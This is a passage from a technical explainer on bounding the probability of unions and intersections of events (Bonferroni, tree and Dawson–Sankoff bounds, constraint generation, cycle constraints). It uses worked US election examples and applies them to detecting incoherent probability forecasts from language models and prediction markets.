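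These limits are also the best possible given only the probabilities of the single events. *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds* credits this result to Fréchet. The union limits can be shown with a wheel of circumference 1 and a pointer that stops at a random place. Each event has an arc of length pᵢ and happens if the pointer stops in that arc. If all the arcs start at the same place, the union is the longest arc. If they lie end to end, going round again where necessary, they cover as much of the wheel as they can, which is min(1, Σ pᵢ). Choosing at random between the two arrangements, with suitable odds, gives any value in between without changing any single probability. Arranging arcs for the events' complements in the same way proves the claim for intersections.

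The range is often wide. If the Democrats have a 40% chance of winning each of three states, their chance of winning at least one can be anything from 40% to 100%.

### A lower bound from pairs

Forecasts for pairs of events narrow this range. Suppose a model gives these seven forecasts for the Democrats:

| States won | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.40 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.40 |
| Wisconsin | 0.40 |
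| Michigan and Pennsylvania | 0.30 |
| Michigan and Wisconsin | 0.30 |
| Pennsylvania and Wisconsin | 0.25 |
| At least one of the three | 0.70 |

All of them pass the tests described so far. Each pair lies between 0 and 0.40, and 0.70 lies between 0.40 and 1.00.

Write pᵢⱼ for the probability that events i and j both happen. The Bonferroni lower bound subtracts the probabilities of all the pairs from the sum of the single probabilities:

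P(at least one) ≥ Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢⱼ, where the second sum covers every pair.

We can prove this bound one atom at a time. An atom in which N of the events happen adds N to the count of single events and N(N − 1)/2 to the count of pairs. The difference is 0 when N is 0, 1 when N is 1 or 2, 0 when N is 3, and negative for larger N. It is therefore at most 1 when at least one of the events happens and 0 when none do, so its average over the atoms, weighted by their probabilities, can't exceed the probability that at least one of the events happens.

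Carlo Emilio Bonferroni used this inequality and its relatives extensively in 1936, but others had proved them earlier. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bonferroni inequalities* traces them to the eighteenth century for discrete probability spaces and to a 1927 paper by Károly Jordan for the general case. The entry's main formula has the upper and lower limits swapped. The full family continues by adding the sum over triples, subtracting the sum over quadruples, and so on. Stopping after an odd number of sums gives an upper bound, and stopping after an even number gives a lower bound.

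For the three states, the bound gives 1.20 − 0.85 = 0.35, which is weaker than the 0.40 from a single state, because it subtracts too much when all three events happen together. Leaving out some events can improve the bound. Winning at least one state in a subset implies winning at least one of the three, so the bound for any subset also holds for the whole group. Michigan and Pennsylvania alone give 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and Pennsylvania and Wisconsin give 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Using the best subset gives the bound that Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017) name after the statistician E. G. Kounias in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*.

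### An upper bound from a tree of pairs

The upper bound also subtracts pairs from the sum of the single probabilities, but only some of them. Draw a dot for each event and connect the dots with m − 1 lines so that every dot can be reached from every other. The result has no loops, and mathematicians call it a spanning tree. For any spanning tree T,

P(at least one) ≤ Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢⱼ, where the second sum covers only the pairs that T connects.

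The proof starts with any one event and adds the others one at a time, each connected by the tree to an event already included. When the proof adds event k, which the tree connects to an earlier event j, the probability of the union grows by the probability that k happens and none of the earlier events does. This is at most the probability that k happens without j, which is pₖ − pⱼₖ. Adding up these steps shows that the probability of the union is at most the sum of the single probabilities minus one pair probability for each line of the tree.

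Kounias proved this in 1968 for star-shaped trees, in which one event connects directly to all the others. *An upper bound for the probability of a union* (Hunter, 1976) proved it for every spanning tree, and K. J. Worsley published the same bound in 1982. In the example, the tree that joins Michigan to the other two states subtracts 0.30 twice and gives an upper bound of 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60. The model's forecast of 0.70 for at least one state is therefore too high to be consistent with its other six forecasts.

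With more events there are many possible trees, and the best is the one whose pairs have the largest total probability. Hunter found it with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from the most to the least probable and keeps each one unless it would close a loop. This algorithm always finds a tree with the largest total, so Yang and colleagues are mistaken when they describe the resulting tree as sub-optimal.

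Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, give an example with four events, with probabilities 0.35, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.20. The most probable pairs are 1–4 (0.030), 1–3 (0.022), 3–4 (0.019) and 2–4 (0.018). The algorithm keeps 1–4 and 1–3, skips 3–4 because it would close a loop, and keeps 2–4. The event probabilities sum to 0.87 and those of the three kept pairs sum to 0.070, so the bound is 0.87 − 0.07 = 0.80, compared with 0.803 for the best star.

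### How good the range is

For the three states, the pair-based bounds reduce the range for the union from 0.40–1.00 to 0.55–0.60. With three events, the single and pair probabilities leave only one unknown, the probability t that all three happen, and the probability of the union is 1.20 − 0.85 + t = 0.35 + t. t can't exceed 0.25, the probability of the least likely pair. It also can't be less than 0.20, because the two pairs that include Michigan have probability 0.30 each, and the probability that at least one of them happens can't exceed Michigan's 0.40. Every t from 0.20 to 0.25 gives all eight atoms non-negative probabilities, so every union probability from 0.55 to 0.60 is coherent with the other six forecasts, and no method can narrow the range further.

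The same calculation gives bounds on the intersection. The single forecasts alone would allow anything from 0 to 0.40 for winning all three states, and the pairs reduce this to 0.20–0.25. In general, an auditor can turn any bound on a union into one on an intersection by applying it to the failures of the events. The probability that both i and j fail is 1 − pᵢ − pⱼ + pᵢⱼ. Putting this into the tree bound gives

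P(all) ≥ Σ pᵢⱼ − Σ (dᵢ − 1)pᵢ,

where the first sum covers the pairs in the tree and dᵢ is the number of lines that meet at event i. For the tree centred on Michigan, this is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.20.

Sometimes the lower bound on a union is above the upper bound. The single and pair forecasts are then inconsistent, even if the model was never asked about the union. If the model had given Pennsylvania and Wisconsin together a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.25, the lower bound would be 0.65 and the upper bound would still be 0.60. Checking each pair separately would not reveal the inconsistency, since every pair forecast would still be between 0 and 0.40.

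With four or more events, even the best tree bound can be higher than the true maximum. Ramachandra and Natarajan solved the full linear program for their four events and found that the probability of the union can't exceed 0.784, so a forecast of 0.79 would pass the tree test at 0.80 and still be incoherent. They also describe a result that the tree bound would be the best possible if each pair probability were only a minimum. The stated pair probabilities are also maximums, and the tree bound doesn't use this. In their example, it doesn't use the fact that events 1 and 2 happen together with probability only 0.001. The section "Contradictions that the checks miss" covers incoherent forecasts like the one at 0.79.

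### Six bets against a forecast of 0.70

The violated tree inequality tells the bettor what to do. It involves six of the seven forecasts, each with coefficient 1, and leaves out the one for Pennsylvania and Wisconsin together. The bettor buys or sells one ticket on each:

| Bet | Cash received |
|---|---|
| Buy Michigan | −0.40 |
| Buy Pennsylvania | −0.40 |
| Buy Wisconsin | −0.40 |
| Sell Michigan and Pennsylvania | 0.30 |
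| Sell Michigan and Wisconsin | 0.30 |
| Sell at least one of the three | 0.70 |
| **Total** | **0.10** |

The bettor starts with 0.10 in hand, and the tickets bought always pay at least as much as the tickets sold cost.

| States the Democrats win | Paid to the bettor | Paid by the bettor | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Any one | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Michigan and one other | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
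| Only Pennsylvania and Wisconsin | 2 | 1 | 1.10 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 0.10 |

The stakes sum to six units, so the guaranteed profit per unit staked is 0.10/6, or about 0.017. No other set of bets guarantees more per unit. Raising the three single forecasts by 1/60 each and lowering the two Michigan pairs and the union by 1/60 each makes the whole set coherent. This is the smallest such change, and it equals the guaranteed profit per unit.

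The arbitrage profit of 0.017 is much smaller than the gap of 0.10 because the error is spread across six forecasts, but it is still well above the 0.005 that rounding can cause.

### Bounds from sums of probabilities

Some bounds can be computed without the individual forecasts, using only the sum of the single probabilities, S₁, and the sum of the pair probabilities, S₂. In the example, S₁ is 1.20 and S₂ is 0.85. The plain Bonferroni bound for the whole group is S₁ − S₂. A tighter bound can be computed from the same two sums, and Yang and colleagues point out that the Bonferroni bound can even be negative with more than three events.

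A better one comes from a family of inequalities, one for each whole number r from 1 to m:

P(at least one) ≥ 2S₁/(r + 1) − 2S₂/(r(r + 1)).

*Bounds on the Error Probability of Raptor Codes under Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2018) uses this family to estimate how often a method of transmitting data fails. The proof again counts the events that happen. In an atom where N events happen, 1 minus the right-hand side equals

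(N − r)(N − r − 1)/(r(r + 1)).

The two factors in the numerator are consecutive whole numbers, so their product is never negative, and the right-hand side never exceeds 1. When N is 0, the right-hand side is 0. Averaging over the atoms gives the inequality.

Setting r to 1 gives S₁ − S₂ again. The best choice of r is 1 plus the whole-number part of 2S₂/S₁, which gives the bound that Donald Dawson and David Sankoff published in 1967. For the three states, 2S₂/S₁ is about 1.42, so r is 2 and the bound is 0.80 − 0.283 = 0.517.

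Yang and colleagues prove that the two sums give no better lower bound than this one by constructing events that attain it. In this example, the Democrats would win only Michigan and Pennsylvania with probability 0.35, all three states with probability 1/6, and none otherwise. The sums are still 1.20 and 0.85, and the union has probability 0.517, but Wisconsin's probability is 1/6 instead of 0.40. That change is consistent with the sums, which is why they give a weaker bound than the 0.55 from the individual forecasts.

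The matching upper bound, which Boros credits first to S. M. Kwerel in 1975, is

P(at least one) ≤ S₁ − 2S₂/m.

This bound is the average of the m star-shaped tree bounds, one centred on each event, because each pair appears in exactly two of the stars. The tree bound uses the best tree, so it is never looser than this average. For the three states, the upper bound is 1.20 − 0.567 = 0.633, so an auditor who knows only the two sums can tell that the forecast of 0.70 is incoherent.

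Prékopa (1988), in *Boole-Bonferroni Inequalities and Linear Programming*, showed how to find such bounds systematically. Let yₖ be the probability that exactly k of the m events happen. Then

y₀ + y₁ + … + yₘ = 1, Σ k yₖ = S₁ and Σ (k(k − 1)/2) yₖ = S₂.

Minimising or maximising y₁ + … + yₘ under these conditions gives the best bounds that the sums allow. This linear program has only m + 1 unknowns instead of one for each atom. If the auditor also knows the sum for all triples, the program has one more equation. *Closed Form Two-Sided Bounds for Probabilities* (Boros and Prékopa, 1989) gives formulas for these bounds, so the auditor doesn't have to solve the program in the common cases.

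*Sharp Bounds on Probabilities Using Linear Programming* (Prékopa, 1990) uses the same unknowns to bound the probability that exactly r, or at least r, of the events occur. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning each of ten northeastern states and a 40% chance of winning both states in any given pair. The average number of pairs they win is 45 × 0.40 = 18. If they win at least nine states, they win at least 36 pairs, so the probability of winning at least nine can't exceed 18/36, or 0.50. This limit is the best possible, since they could win nine states half the time and one state the other half. With only the single-state forecasts, the limit would be 5/9, about 0.56.

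Bounds can also be computed from the sum, for each event, of the probabilities of the pairs it belongs to. These sums keep more information than the total over all pairs, but less than the individual pair probabilities. Boros and Lee (2021), in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*, compared bounds of this type with the best possible ones on randomly generated problems. The upper bounds were on average 5.6% too high with 7 events and 16.6% with 18, while the lower bounds were only about 1% to 2.5% off throughout. Boros and Lee reduced the average error in the upper bounds to 3.5% and 13.7%, respectively, by adding extra inequalities.

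### The number of forecasts and the time

The table shows how many forecasts each bound needs, not counting the forecast for the union itself, and how the computing time grows with the number of events.

| Bound on the union of m events | Forecasts needed | With 50 events | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single, or sum of singles | m | 50 | Proportional to m |
| Tree chosen in advance | 2m − 1 | 99 | Proportional to m |
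| Best tree | m(m + 1)/2 | 1,275 | About m² |
| Bonferroni, all events | m(m + 1)/2 | 1,275 | About m² |
| Bonferroni, best subset | m(m + 1)/2 | 1,275 | Up to 2ᵐ subsets |
| Bounds from S₁ and S₂ | Two sums | 2 | Constant, given the sums |

For most of these bounds, asking the questions takes far longer than the arithmetic. A computer can find the best tree for 50 events in a fraction of a second, but the forecasts require 1,275 separate sessions with the model. An auditor can avoid most of these sessions by choosing the tree first and asking about only the pairs in it. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) similarly uses a chain for robot paths, pairing each event only with the next. Any tree gives a valid bound, and the bound will be good if the auditor picks pairs of events that are likely to happen together, such as wins in neighbouring states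 with similar voters.

The best-subset bound is the exception, because fifty events have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Dudík and colleagues check every subset only for small groups of events and use an approximate search for larger ones. "Searching for violated bounds by constraint generation" describes how such searches work.

The sums can also be easier to obtain than the individual forecasts they add up. S₁ is the expected number of events that happen, so a forecast of how many states a party will win gives S₁ directly. An auditor could estimate S₂ by asking about a random sample of pairs. A violation would then be strong evidence of incoherence but not proof, because the sample might be unrepresentative.

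### Where the bounds become too loose

Bounds computed from the forecasts for individual events work well when the events are rare. If ten events each have a probability of 1%, the probability of their union is at most 10%, so a forecast of 15% for the union is incoherent. For events of moderate probability, the sum soon exceeds 100%, as it does with three events at 40% each, and the upper bound then excludes nothing.

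Pair forecasts help only if the events overlap heavily or are few. Suppose every event has probability 0.50 and every pair 0.40. The tree bound for m such events is 0.50m − 0.40(m − 1) = 0.10m + 0.40. With three events this is 0.70, and with six or more it is at least 1. For fifty events, the Dawson–Sankoff bound gives a lower limit of 0.62, so any forecast from 0.62 to 1 for the probability of at least one event passes. No other method could reject any of these forecasts, because they are all coherent with the forecasts for the single events and pairs. To narrow the range, the auditor would have to ask about larger combinations.

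Pairwise probabilities can add little to the upper bound on a union when the events are pairwise independent, meaning that the probability of any two occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that the tree bound is the best possible for such events, and that the simple union bound is at most a third higher. Two events with probability 0.50 each reach this limit, with a tree bound of 0.75 and a union bound of 1. The tree bound becomes useless once the probabilities of all the events except the most likely one sum to more than 1.

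For example, suppose 20 events are pairwise independent and each has probability 0.1. If they were fully independent, the probability of at least one occurring would be 0.88. The upper bound from the pairwise probabilities is 1. The best Bonferroni lower bound over subsets of the events is 0.55, while the Dawson–Sankoff lower bound is 0.70, even though it uses only the sums of the individual and pairwise probabilities. An auditor who has all the pairwise probabilities should therefore compute both lower bounds.

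Bounds with many terms are also sensitive to small errors. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* warns that errors in the individual terms can make a Bonferroni bound meaningless when there are many terms. For the twenty events, the Dawson–Sankoff inequality involves 211 forecasts, and the matching bets require a total stake of about 78 units. Rounding every forecast to a whole percentage could produce a gap of up to 0.39. If the model gave "at least one" a probability of 0.60, the inequality would fail by 0.10, which rounding alone could explain, and the bets would earn only 0.0013 per unit staked. For the three states, the same gap of 0.10 gave a profit of 0.017 per unit, more than ten times as much.

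## Searching for violated bounds by constraint generation

Each spanning tree connecting fifty events gives an upper bound on the probability that at least one of them happens. There are 50⁴⁸ such trees, about 3.6 × 10⁸¹, and Bonferroni subsets add about 10¹⁵ lower bounds. No computer could list all these inequalities, but an auditor doesn't need to. Kruskal's algorithm uses the 1,225 pair forecasts to find the tightest tree bound, and a forecast that satisfies that bound satisfies all the other tree bounds too.

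Such a procedure is called a separation oracle. It takes a set of forecasts and returns an inequality that they violate, or reports that it found none. Constraint generation uses an oracle to solve problems with too many inequalities to list. It starts with a few inequalities, finds the best solution that satisfies them, and calls the oracle on that solution. If the oracle returns a violated inequality, the program adds it to the list and solves the problem again. The list usually stays short because most of the inequalities are never needed.

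Dudík and colleagues applied the method to probability forecasts in 2012, in a program that sets prices for a betting market. They call their oracle incomplete because it searches only a few families of inequalities. Forecasts can therefore pass even if they violate an inequality outside those families.

### The loop for a table of forecasts

Prices in a market change with every trade, whereas an auditor has a fixed table of a model's answers. For such a table, the method could look like this:

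```
p = the stated forecasts
q = p                      (working copy)
bounds = empty list
D = 0

repeat:
    v = a local rule that q violates
    if there is none:
        v = the most violated tree or Bonferroni bound
    if there is still none:
        stop
    add v to bounds
    q = the point closest to p that satisfies every bound in the list
    D = the largest difference between p and q

report bounds and D
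```

Each local rule, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, involves only a few forecasts, so a program can list and test every such rule. For each question about a union, the program then runs Kruskal's algorithm to find the upper bound and looks for the subset of events that gives the tightest Bonferroni lower bound. It handles intersections by applying the same bounds to the union of the events' complements. The auditor can set the program to ignore violations that rounding could explain.

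The step that moves the forecasts is a linear program with one inequality for each recorded bound, so it can stay small even if the question set has 2⁵¹ atoms. "Closest" means minimizing the largest change to any single forecast, which is the same distance used for the arbitrage profit. Changes are always measured from the stated forecasts, not from the previous position of q.

Moving the forecasts matters because it reveals conflicts between bounds. A table may satisfy one bound only because it violates another.

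An auditor will rarely have a forecast for every pair of events. The tree search can skip the missing pairs, because subtracting fewer pair probabilities only loosens an upper bound. The Bonferroni search has to keep to subsets in which the model has forecast every pair, because subtracting too little would make the lower bound too high and could produce a false alarm.

### Seven forecasts and two rounds

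This example uses the seven questions about Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin from the previous section, with two answers changed. The model now gives the Democrats a 4% chance of winning both Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and a 78% chance of winning at least one of the three states. The table shows how the loop changes the forecasts.

| States won | Stated | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
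| Michigan | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Wisconsin | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Michigan and Pennsylvania | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Michigan and Wisconsin | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Pennsylvania and Wisconsin | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| At least one of the three | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| **Largest change (D)** | | **0.03** | **0.04** |

In round 1, the stated forecasts pass every local rule, but the best tree bound caps the union at 0.60, so the forecast of 0.78 is too high by 0.18. Six forecasts appear in this bound, and moving each by 0.03 is enough to satisfy it. The best Bonferroni subset, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, gives a lower bound on the union of 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, which the stated 0.78 satisfies.

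After the move, the union no longer meets the Bonferroni lower bound. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin now stand at 0.43 each, so the bound has risen to 0.86 − 0.04 = 0.82, while the union has fallen to 0.75. The program records this bound as well and looks for the closest point to the stated forecasts that satisfies both bounds. Several points are equally close, and the table shows one of them. In round 3, both bounds equal the union's forecast of 0.76. The search finds no other violation, so the loop stops.

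Adding the two recorded bounds together cancels the union and the single forecasts for Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Four forecasts remain:

P(Michigan and Pennsylvania) + P(Michigan and Wisconsin) ≤ P(Michigan) + P(Pennsylvania and Wisconsin).

The search started from a suspicious forecast for the union, but the worst contradiction is among four other forecasts. As in the previous section, the forecasts for Michigan and its two pairs imply at least a 20% chance of winning all three states, yet the model gives the Democrats only a 4% chance of winning both Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. With this gap of 0.16, a bettor who spreads the stake over the four forecasts is guaranteed a profit of 0.04 per unit staked.

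### What it means when the loop stops

The stated forecasts violate the first bound that the loop records, which proves that they are incoherent. Anyone can check this by hand, without trusting the program. The stated forecasts may satisfy bounds from later rounds, as they satisfied the Bonferroni bound in the example.

D is a lower limit on the arbitrage profit. The recorded bounds define a relaxation that contains every coherent set of forecasts, so the relaxation's nearest point can't be farther away than the nearest coherent point. New bounds can raise D but never lower it. An auditor can therefore stop after any round and report the current value.

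In the example, the final forecasts are coherent because a probability distribution produces them: 24% for no wins, 16% each for Pennsylvania alone and Wisconsin alone, 18% each for the two pairs that include Michigan, and 8% for all three. The arbitrage profit is therefore exactly 0.04. Such a distribution is usually harder to write down, and the true profit may be larger than D. If the loop stops immediately with D equal to 0, the auditor has learned only that the search found no violation.

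If the oracle is complete, the search stops only when no constraint is violated. *Designing a Combinatorial Financial Options Market* (Wang, Pennock and colleagues, 2021) uses such an oracle to match orders for stock options. The oracle looks for the future share prices that would be worst for the exchange, and once those prices violate no constraint, the match is the best possible. Matching 150 orders took an average of 4 seconds with two stocks and 72 seconds with twenty. The oracle relies on integer programming, which the section "Exact checking and the cost of a large audit" covers.

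Even an incomplete search can improve the forecasts. Dragonevskiy's result on the Brier score also covers relaxations, so moving the forecasts to the nearest point of a relaxation, in straight-line distance, lowers the sum of squared errors in every atom by at least the square of the distance moved. The move in round 1 is also the shortest by this measure, because it changes six forecasts equally. Its squared length is 6 × 0.03² = 0.0054, so the Brier score, averaged over the seven questions, improves slightly, by at least about 0.0008, whoever wins.

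### The market that Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock designed

During the 2012 Republican primaries, the Irish betting site Intrade took bets on whether Mitt Romney would win Iowa and on whether he would win the first five primaries, including Iowa. It ran the two markets separately, so the second price could rise above the first. A fully coherent market would have to maintain a probability distribution over all the atoms, meaning every complete combination of outcomes. In Dudík and colleagues' experiments, such a market couldn't handle more than 20 states.

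Their design lies between the two. A program called a market maker offers a price for every ticket and raises it as people buy. It sorts tickets into small groups whose events exclude one another and cover every possibility, such as the four results that two states can produce. Within a group, the price of ticket i is

e^(θᵢ/B) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ/B),

where θᵢ is the number of tickets of type i sold so far and B controls how slowly prices move. These prices always sum to 1, so an event and its negation can never conflict. A language model gives no such guarantee, and an auditor has to test that rule separately.

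Prices in different groups can conflict, and the market maker looks for conflicts in three ways. One is to check local constraints, which connect each group to the single events. For instance, the price of winning both Ohio and Florida plus the price of winning Ohio but losing Florida must equal the price of winning Ohio. A combination of three or more events can't cost more than any single event in it.

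The second search covers the Bonferroni bounds, which Dudík and colleagues call clique constraints. For a small group of events, the program tries every subset. For a larger one, it searches for a subset S with a high value of

Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢⱼ, where both sums cover only events in S.

Adding event k to S changes this value by pₖ minus the probabilities of the pairs that k forms with members of S. The larger S is, the more pairs there are to subtract. These diminishing returns make the function submodular. It is also non-monotone, because adding an event can lower the value. Dudík and colleagues use a local search that Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák published in 2007. It guarantees at least a fixed fraction of the maximum value.

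That guarantee is weak for an auditor. If the fraction were one half and the best subset gave a lower bound of 0.60, the search might return a bound of 0.30, and a forecast of 0.50 would pass even though it violates the 0.60 bound. Any violation the search finds is still real.

These bounds also include the rule that winning three states can't be more likely than winning two of them, which the local constraints omit. This rule is the Bonferroni bound applied to failing to win each of those two states.

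The third search finds the tightest tree bound, as a maximum spanning tree.

The market maker corrects a conflict by trading against itself. Each violated inequality describes a bundle of tickets that costs less than it is certain to pay. The market maker buys the bundle, which raises the prices that are too low and lowers those that are too high. It handles one inequality at a time, and the work for each is proportional to the number of prices in that inequality. If later trades make a purchase unnecessary, the market maker can sell part of it back. An earlier design by Jacob Abernethy and colleagues removed every detectable conflict before quoting any price, which would be too slow for even a medium-sized market. Dudík and colleagues quote prices immediately and make corrections separately.

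The market maker's method of filling in missing prices doesn't carry over to an audit. When someone bets on three states together, the market maker creates any missing pair tickets and sets each one's starting price to the product of the two single prices. An auditor who filled gaps in a table this way would be assuming that the events are independent, and a contradiction that depended on such a number would not show that the model's own judgments were inconsistent.

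### The test on 2008 election forecasts

Dudík and colleagues tested their market on human judgments, not on forecasts by a language model. Before the 2008 US presidential election, about 16,000 people answered a Princeton University survey on whether Barack Obama or John McCain would win particular states and combinations of up to three states. The researchers ran a 50-state test using all the answers and a smaller test using only those about the ten states that appeared most often.

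| Question type | 10 states | 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 27,754 | 134,841 |
| Both of two results | 2,280 | 57,789 |
| At least one of two | 2,327 | 57,789 |
| All of three | 399 | 57,789 |
| At least one of three | 387 | 57,789 |
| **Total judgments** | **33,147** | **365,997** |

The researchers turned each judgment into a simulated trader with a fixed budget. The traders arrived in random order, and each had one turn, buying tickets until the price reached the trader's estimate or the money ran out. The starting prices for single states came from polls taken five months before the election. They compared the final prices with the real results, using a squared-error score and a logarithmic score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

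With ten states, there are only 1,024 atoms, so the researchers could also run a fully coherent market. The constraint-generation market had the best squared-error score of the three designs and was competitive with the fully coherent market on the logarithmic score. It clearly beat separate markets at all but the smallest budgets. With fifty states, a fully coherent market was infeasible, and constraint generation again beat separate markets.

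Once budgets were large enough, adding Bonferroni constraints to the local ones improved the overall score, adding tree constraints improved it more, and adding both gave a substantial further gain. Dudík and colleagues attribute this gain to one family limiting probabilities from below and the other from above. The order was the same for combinations of three events, but for combinations of two, the local constraints alone did better. This may be because correcting a poor three-state forecast also shifts the pair forecasts in the same inequality, and those may have been good.

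For an auditor, this is indirect evidence, because the scores measure how accurate the corrected prices were in one election, not how many contradictions the search found. The test also ignored who made each judgment, so one person's estimate for Ohio could contradict another person's estimate for Ohio and Florida even if each person's own estimates were coherent.

Part of the advantage also came from how the markets handled large bets. When a trader with a large budget pushed a price too far, constraint generation immediately pulled it back towards related prices, while in the other designs it stayed there until later traders pushed it back. This may explain how an incomplete search could beat a market with no contradictions.

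The searches were easy because no question combined more than three events. Each question therefore had at most seven subsets and three trees, few enough to list. The experiment provides little evidence about how well the approximate search works on large combinations.

### The public market of 2012

The researchers saw larger combinations when they opened a market to the public. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes WiseQ, a play-money game that ran from 16 September 2012 to election day, 6 November. Its 437 players made 3,137 trades on presidential, congressional and state elections and on employment figures.

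People could bet on how many states in a region a party would win. For each such question, the market maker added two equations. If qₖ is the price of winning exactly k states, then

Σ k qₖ = S₁ and Σ k² qₖ = S₁ + 2S₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the single and pair probabilities, as before. These equations need no search, because there are only two for each count.

People could also bet on whether the Republicans would win an unbroken chain of neighbouring states from Mexico to Canada. There are a great many possible chains, and each gives a lower bound on the answer. If A₁ to Aₙ are Republican victories in the states along one chain, then

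P(some chain) ≥ P(A₁) − P(A₁ and not A₂) − … − P(Aₙ₋₁ and not Aₙ).

Suppose the Republicans have a 97% chance of winning Texas. The chain continues through Oklahoma, Kansas, Nebraska, South Dakota and North Dakota, and at each of the five borders there is a 1% chance that they win the state before it and lose the one after. The probability of a Republican chain from Mexico to Canada is then at least 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92, so a forecast of 0.85 would be incoherent. To find the best chain, the program treats each of these probabilities as the length of a road and looks for the shortest route from Mexico to Canada. The researchers added another rule by looking at the map. A Republican chain from Mexico to Canada would cut off any Democratic chain from the Atlantic to the Pacific, so the two probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

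By the end, the market had 17,222 types of ticket and 20,983 constraints. The searches had produced only 261 of the constraints, or 1.2%, and the program had created the rest automatically along with the tickets. The searches added 92 constraints in the seven weeks of trading before election night and 169 on the night itself, when results came in and prices moved to 0 or 1. A language model's answers might need many more, because the market's starting prices were designed to fit together and its local constraints constantly corrected prices after that.

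Dudík and colleagues then replayed the trades in separate markets. With the best setting of B for each design, the market with constraints had better logarithmic scores on all three groups of questions they examined. On squared error, it had a clear advantage only for Senate, House and governors' races, and separate markets were slightly better for presidential races. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) later added a method for removing the contradictions that constraint generation leaves behind, and this improved on constraint generation alone in a replay of basketball bets.

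### Contradictions around a ring

In the example worked by hand, the loop took two rounds to find a clash between four forecasts. In *New Outer Bounds on the Marginal Polytope* (2007), Sontag and Jaakkola describe an oracle that finds such clashes directly, and use it to estimate probabilities in large statistical models.

Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 50% chance in each of Arizona, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina, and makes these forecasts for pairs:

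| States won | Forecast | Chance of different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona and Nevada | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Nevada and Georgia | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Georgia and North Carolina | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| North Carolina and Arizona | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the probability that the two states have different winners, which is the sum of the two single probabilities minus twice the pair probability. If North Carolina and Arizona have different winners, the winner must change somewhere along the chain from Arizona through Nevada and Georgia to North Carolina. The model's forecasts for the links in that chain limit the chance of a change to 0.30, but its forecasts for Arizona and North Carolina imply 0.50. The tree and Bonferroni searches have no union forecast to examine here. Deleting any one of the four pairs makes the forecasts coherent.

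The general rule comes from walking around a ring of events and counting how often the answer changes. The walk ends where it began, so the number of changes is even. Now choose an odd number of links in the ring. No atom can have a change on every chosen link and on no other, because that would make an odd number of changes. Every atom therefore has either a chosen link with the same answer at both ends or another link with different answers, and so

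Σ P(same answer), over the chosen links, + Σ P(different answers), over the other links, ≥ 1.

If we choose the link between North Carolina and Arizona, the left side is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80, and the forecasts violate the rule. The matching bets involve six forecasts and guarantee about 0.017 per unit staked.

The number of these cycle constraints grows exponentially, but a shortest-path search can check them all. The program builds a graph with two copies of the set of events. For every pair in the table, it connects the two events within each copy by an edge whose length is the probability that their answers differ, and across the copies by an edge whose length is the probability that their answers match. A path from an event's first copy to its second must cross between the copies an odd number of times, so its length is the left side of a cycle constraint. If the shortest such path is shorter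 than 1, a constraint is violated. With n events, the running time grows as n² log n plus n times the number of pairs, which is trivial for the fifty states.

If the model has forecast every pair, checking rings of three events is enough, because the constraints for longer rings follow from theirs. Fifty events then have 78,400 cycle constraints, few enough for a computer to check one by one. The path search is more useful when the auditor has asked about only some of the pairs.

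Sontag and Jaakkola put the search in a loop like the one above and added up to n violated constraints in each round. On artificial problems with 100 variables in a grid, ten rounds were enough to satisfy every cycle constraint. Problems with only 20 variables but every pair connected took many more rounds. In tests with ten variables, the cycle constraints gave almost the same accuracy as the exact polytope.

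This oracle is complete for some question sets. If the model has forecast only single events and pairs, the questions can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each event and a line for each pair. The local and cycle constraints describe the coherent polytope exactly if no sequence of deleting lines and dots and merging neighbouring dots can reduce this graph to four dots that are all joined to one another. A single ring of fifty states meets this condition. An auditor who chose the pairs to meet it could treat a search that finds no violations as proof of coherence.

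### Use on language model forecasts

No published study appears to have run constraint generation on a language model's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues applied a fixed list of checks to small groups of questions. Andrews and Sarkar were able to solve the full linear program over all the atoms because their events came from dividing the range of a single number.

The closest work is an experiment in which Dragonevskiy trained a small network to find profitable bets against the probabilities given by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small but much larger open model. The network divides a budget among eight possible bets, each on two statements. Four of the bets are on genuinely related statements. The other four are decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one, and can never guarantee a profit. The network's only inputs are the prices and surface features such as negation words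 and shared vocabulary. During training, the share of the budget it put on genuine bets rose from about half to 75%.

This network learns to recognise related statements, while the oracles in this section require those statements to be identified beforehand. But it chooses from a short list of pairs and doesn't search for inequalities that combine many forecasts. It is still unknown how many contradictions a tree, Bonferroni or cycle search would find in a large table of language model forecasts, beyond those that the local rules already catch.

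## Exact checking and the cost of a large audit

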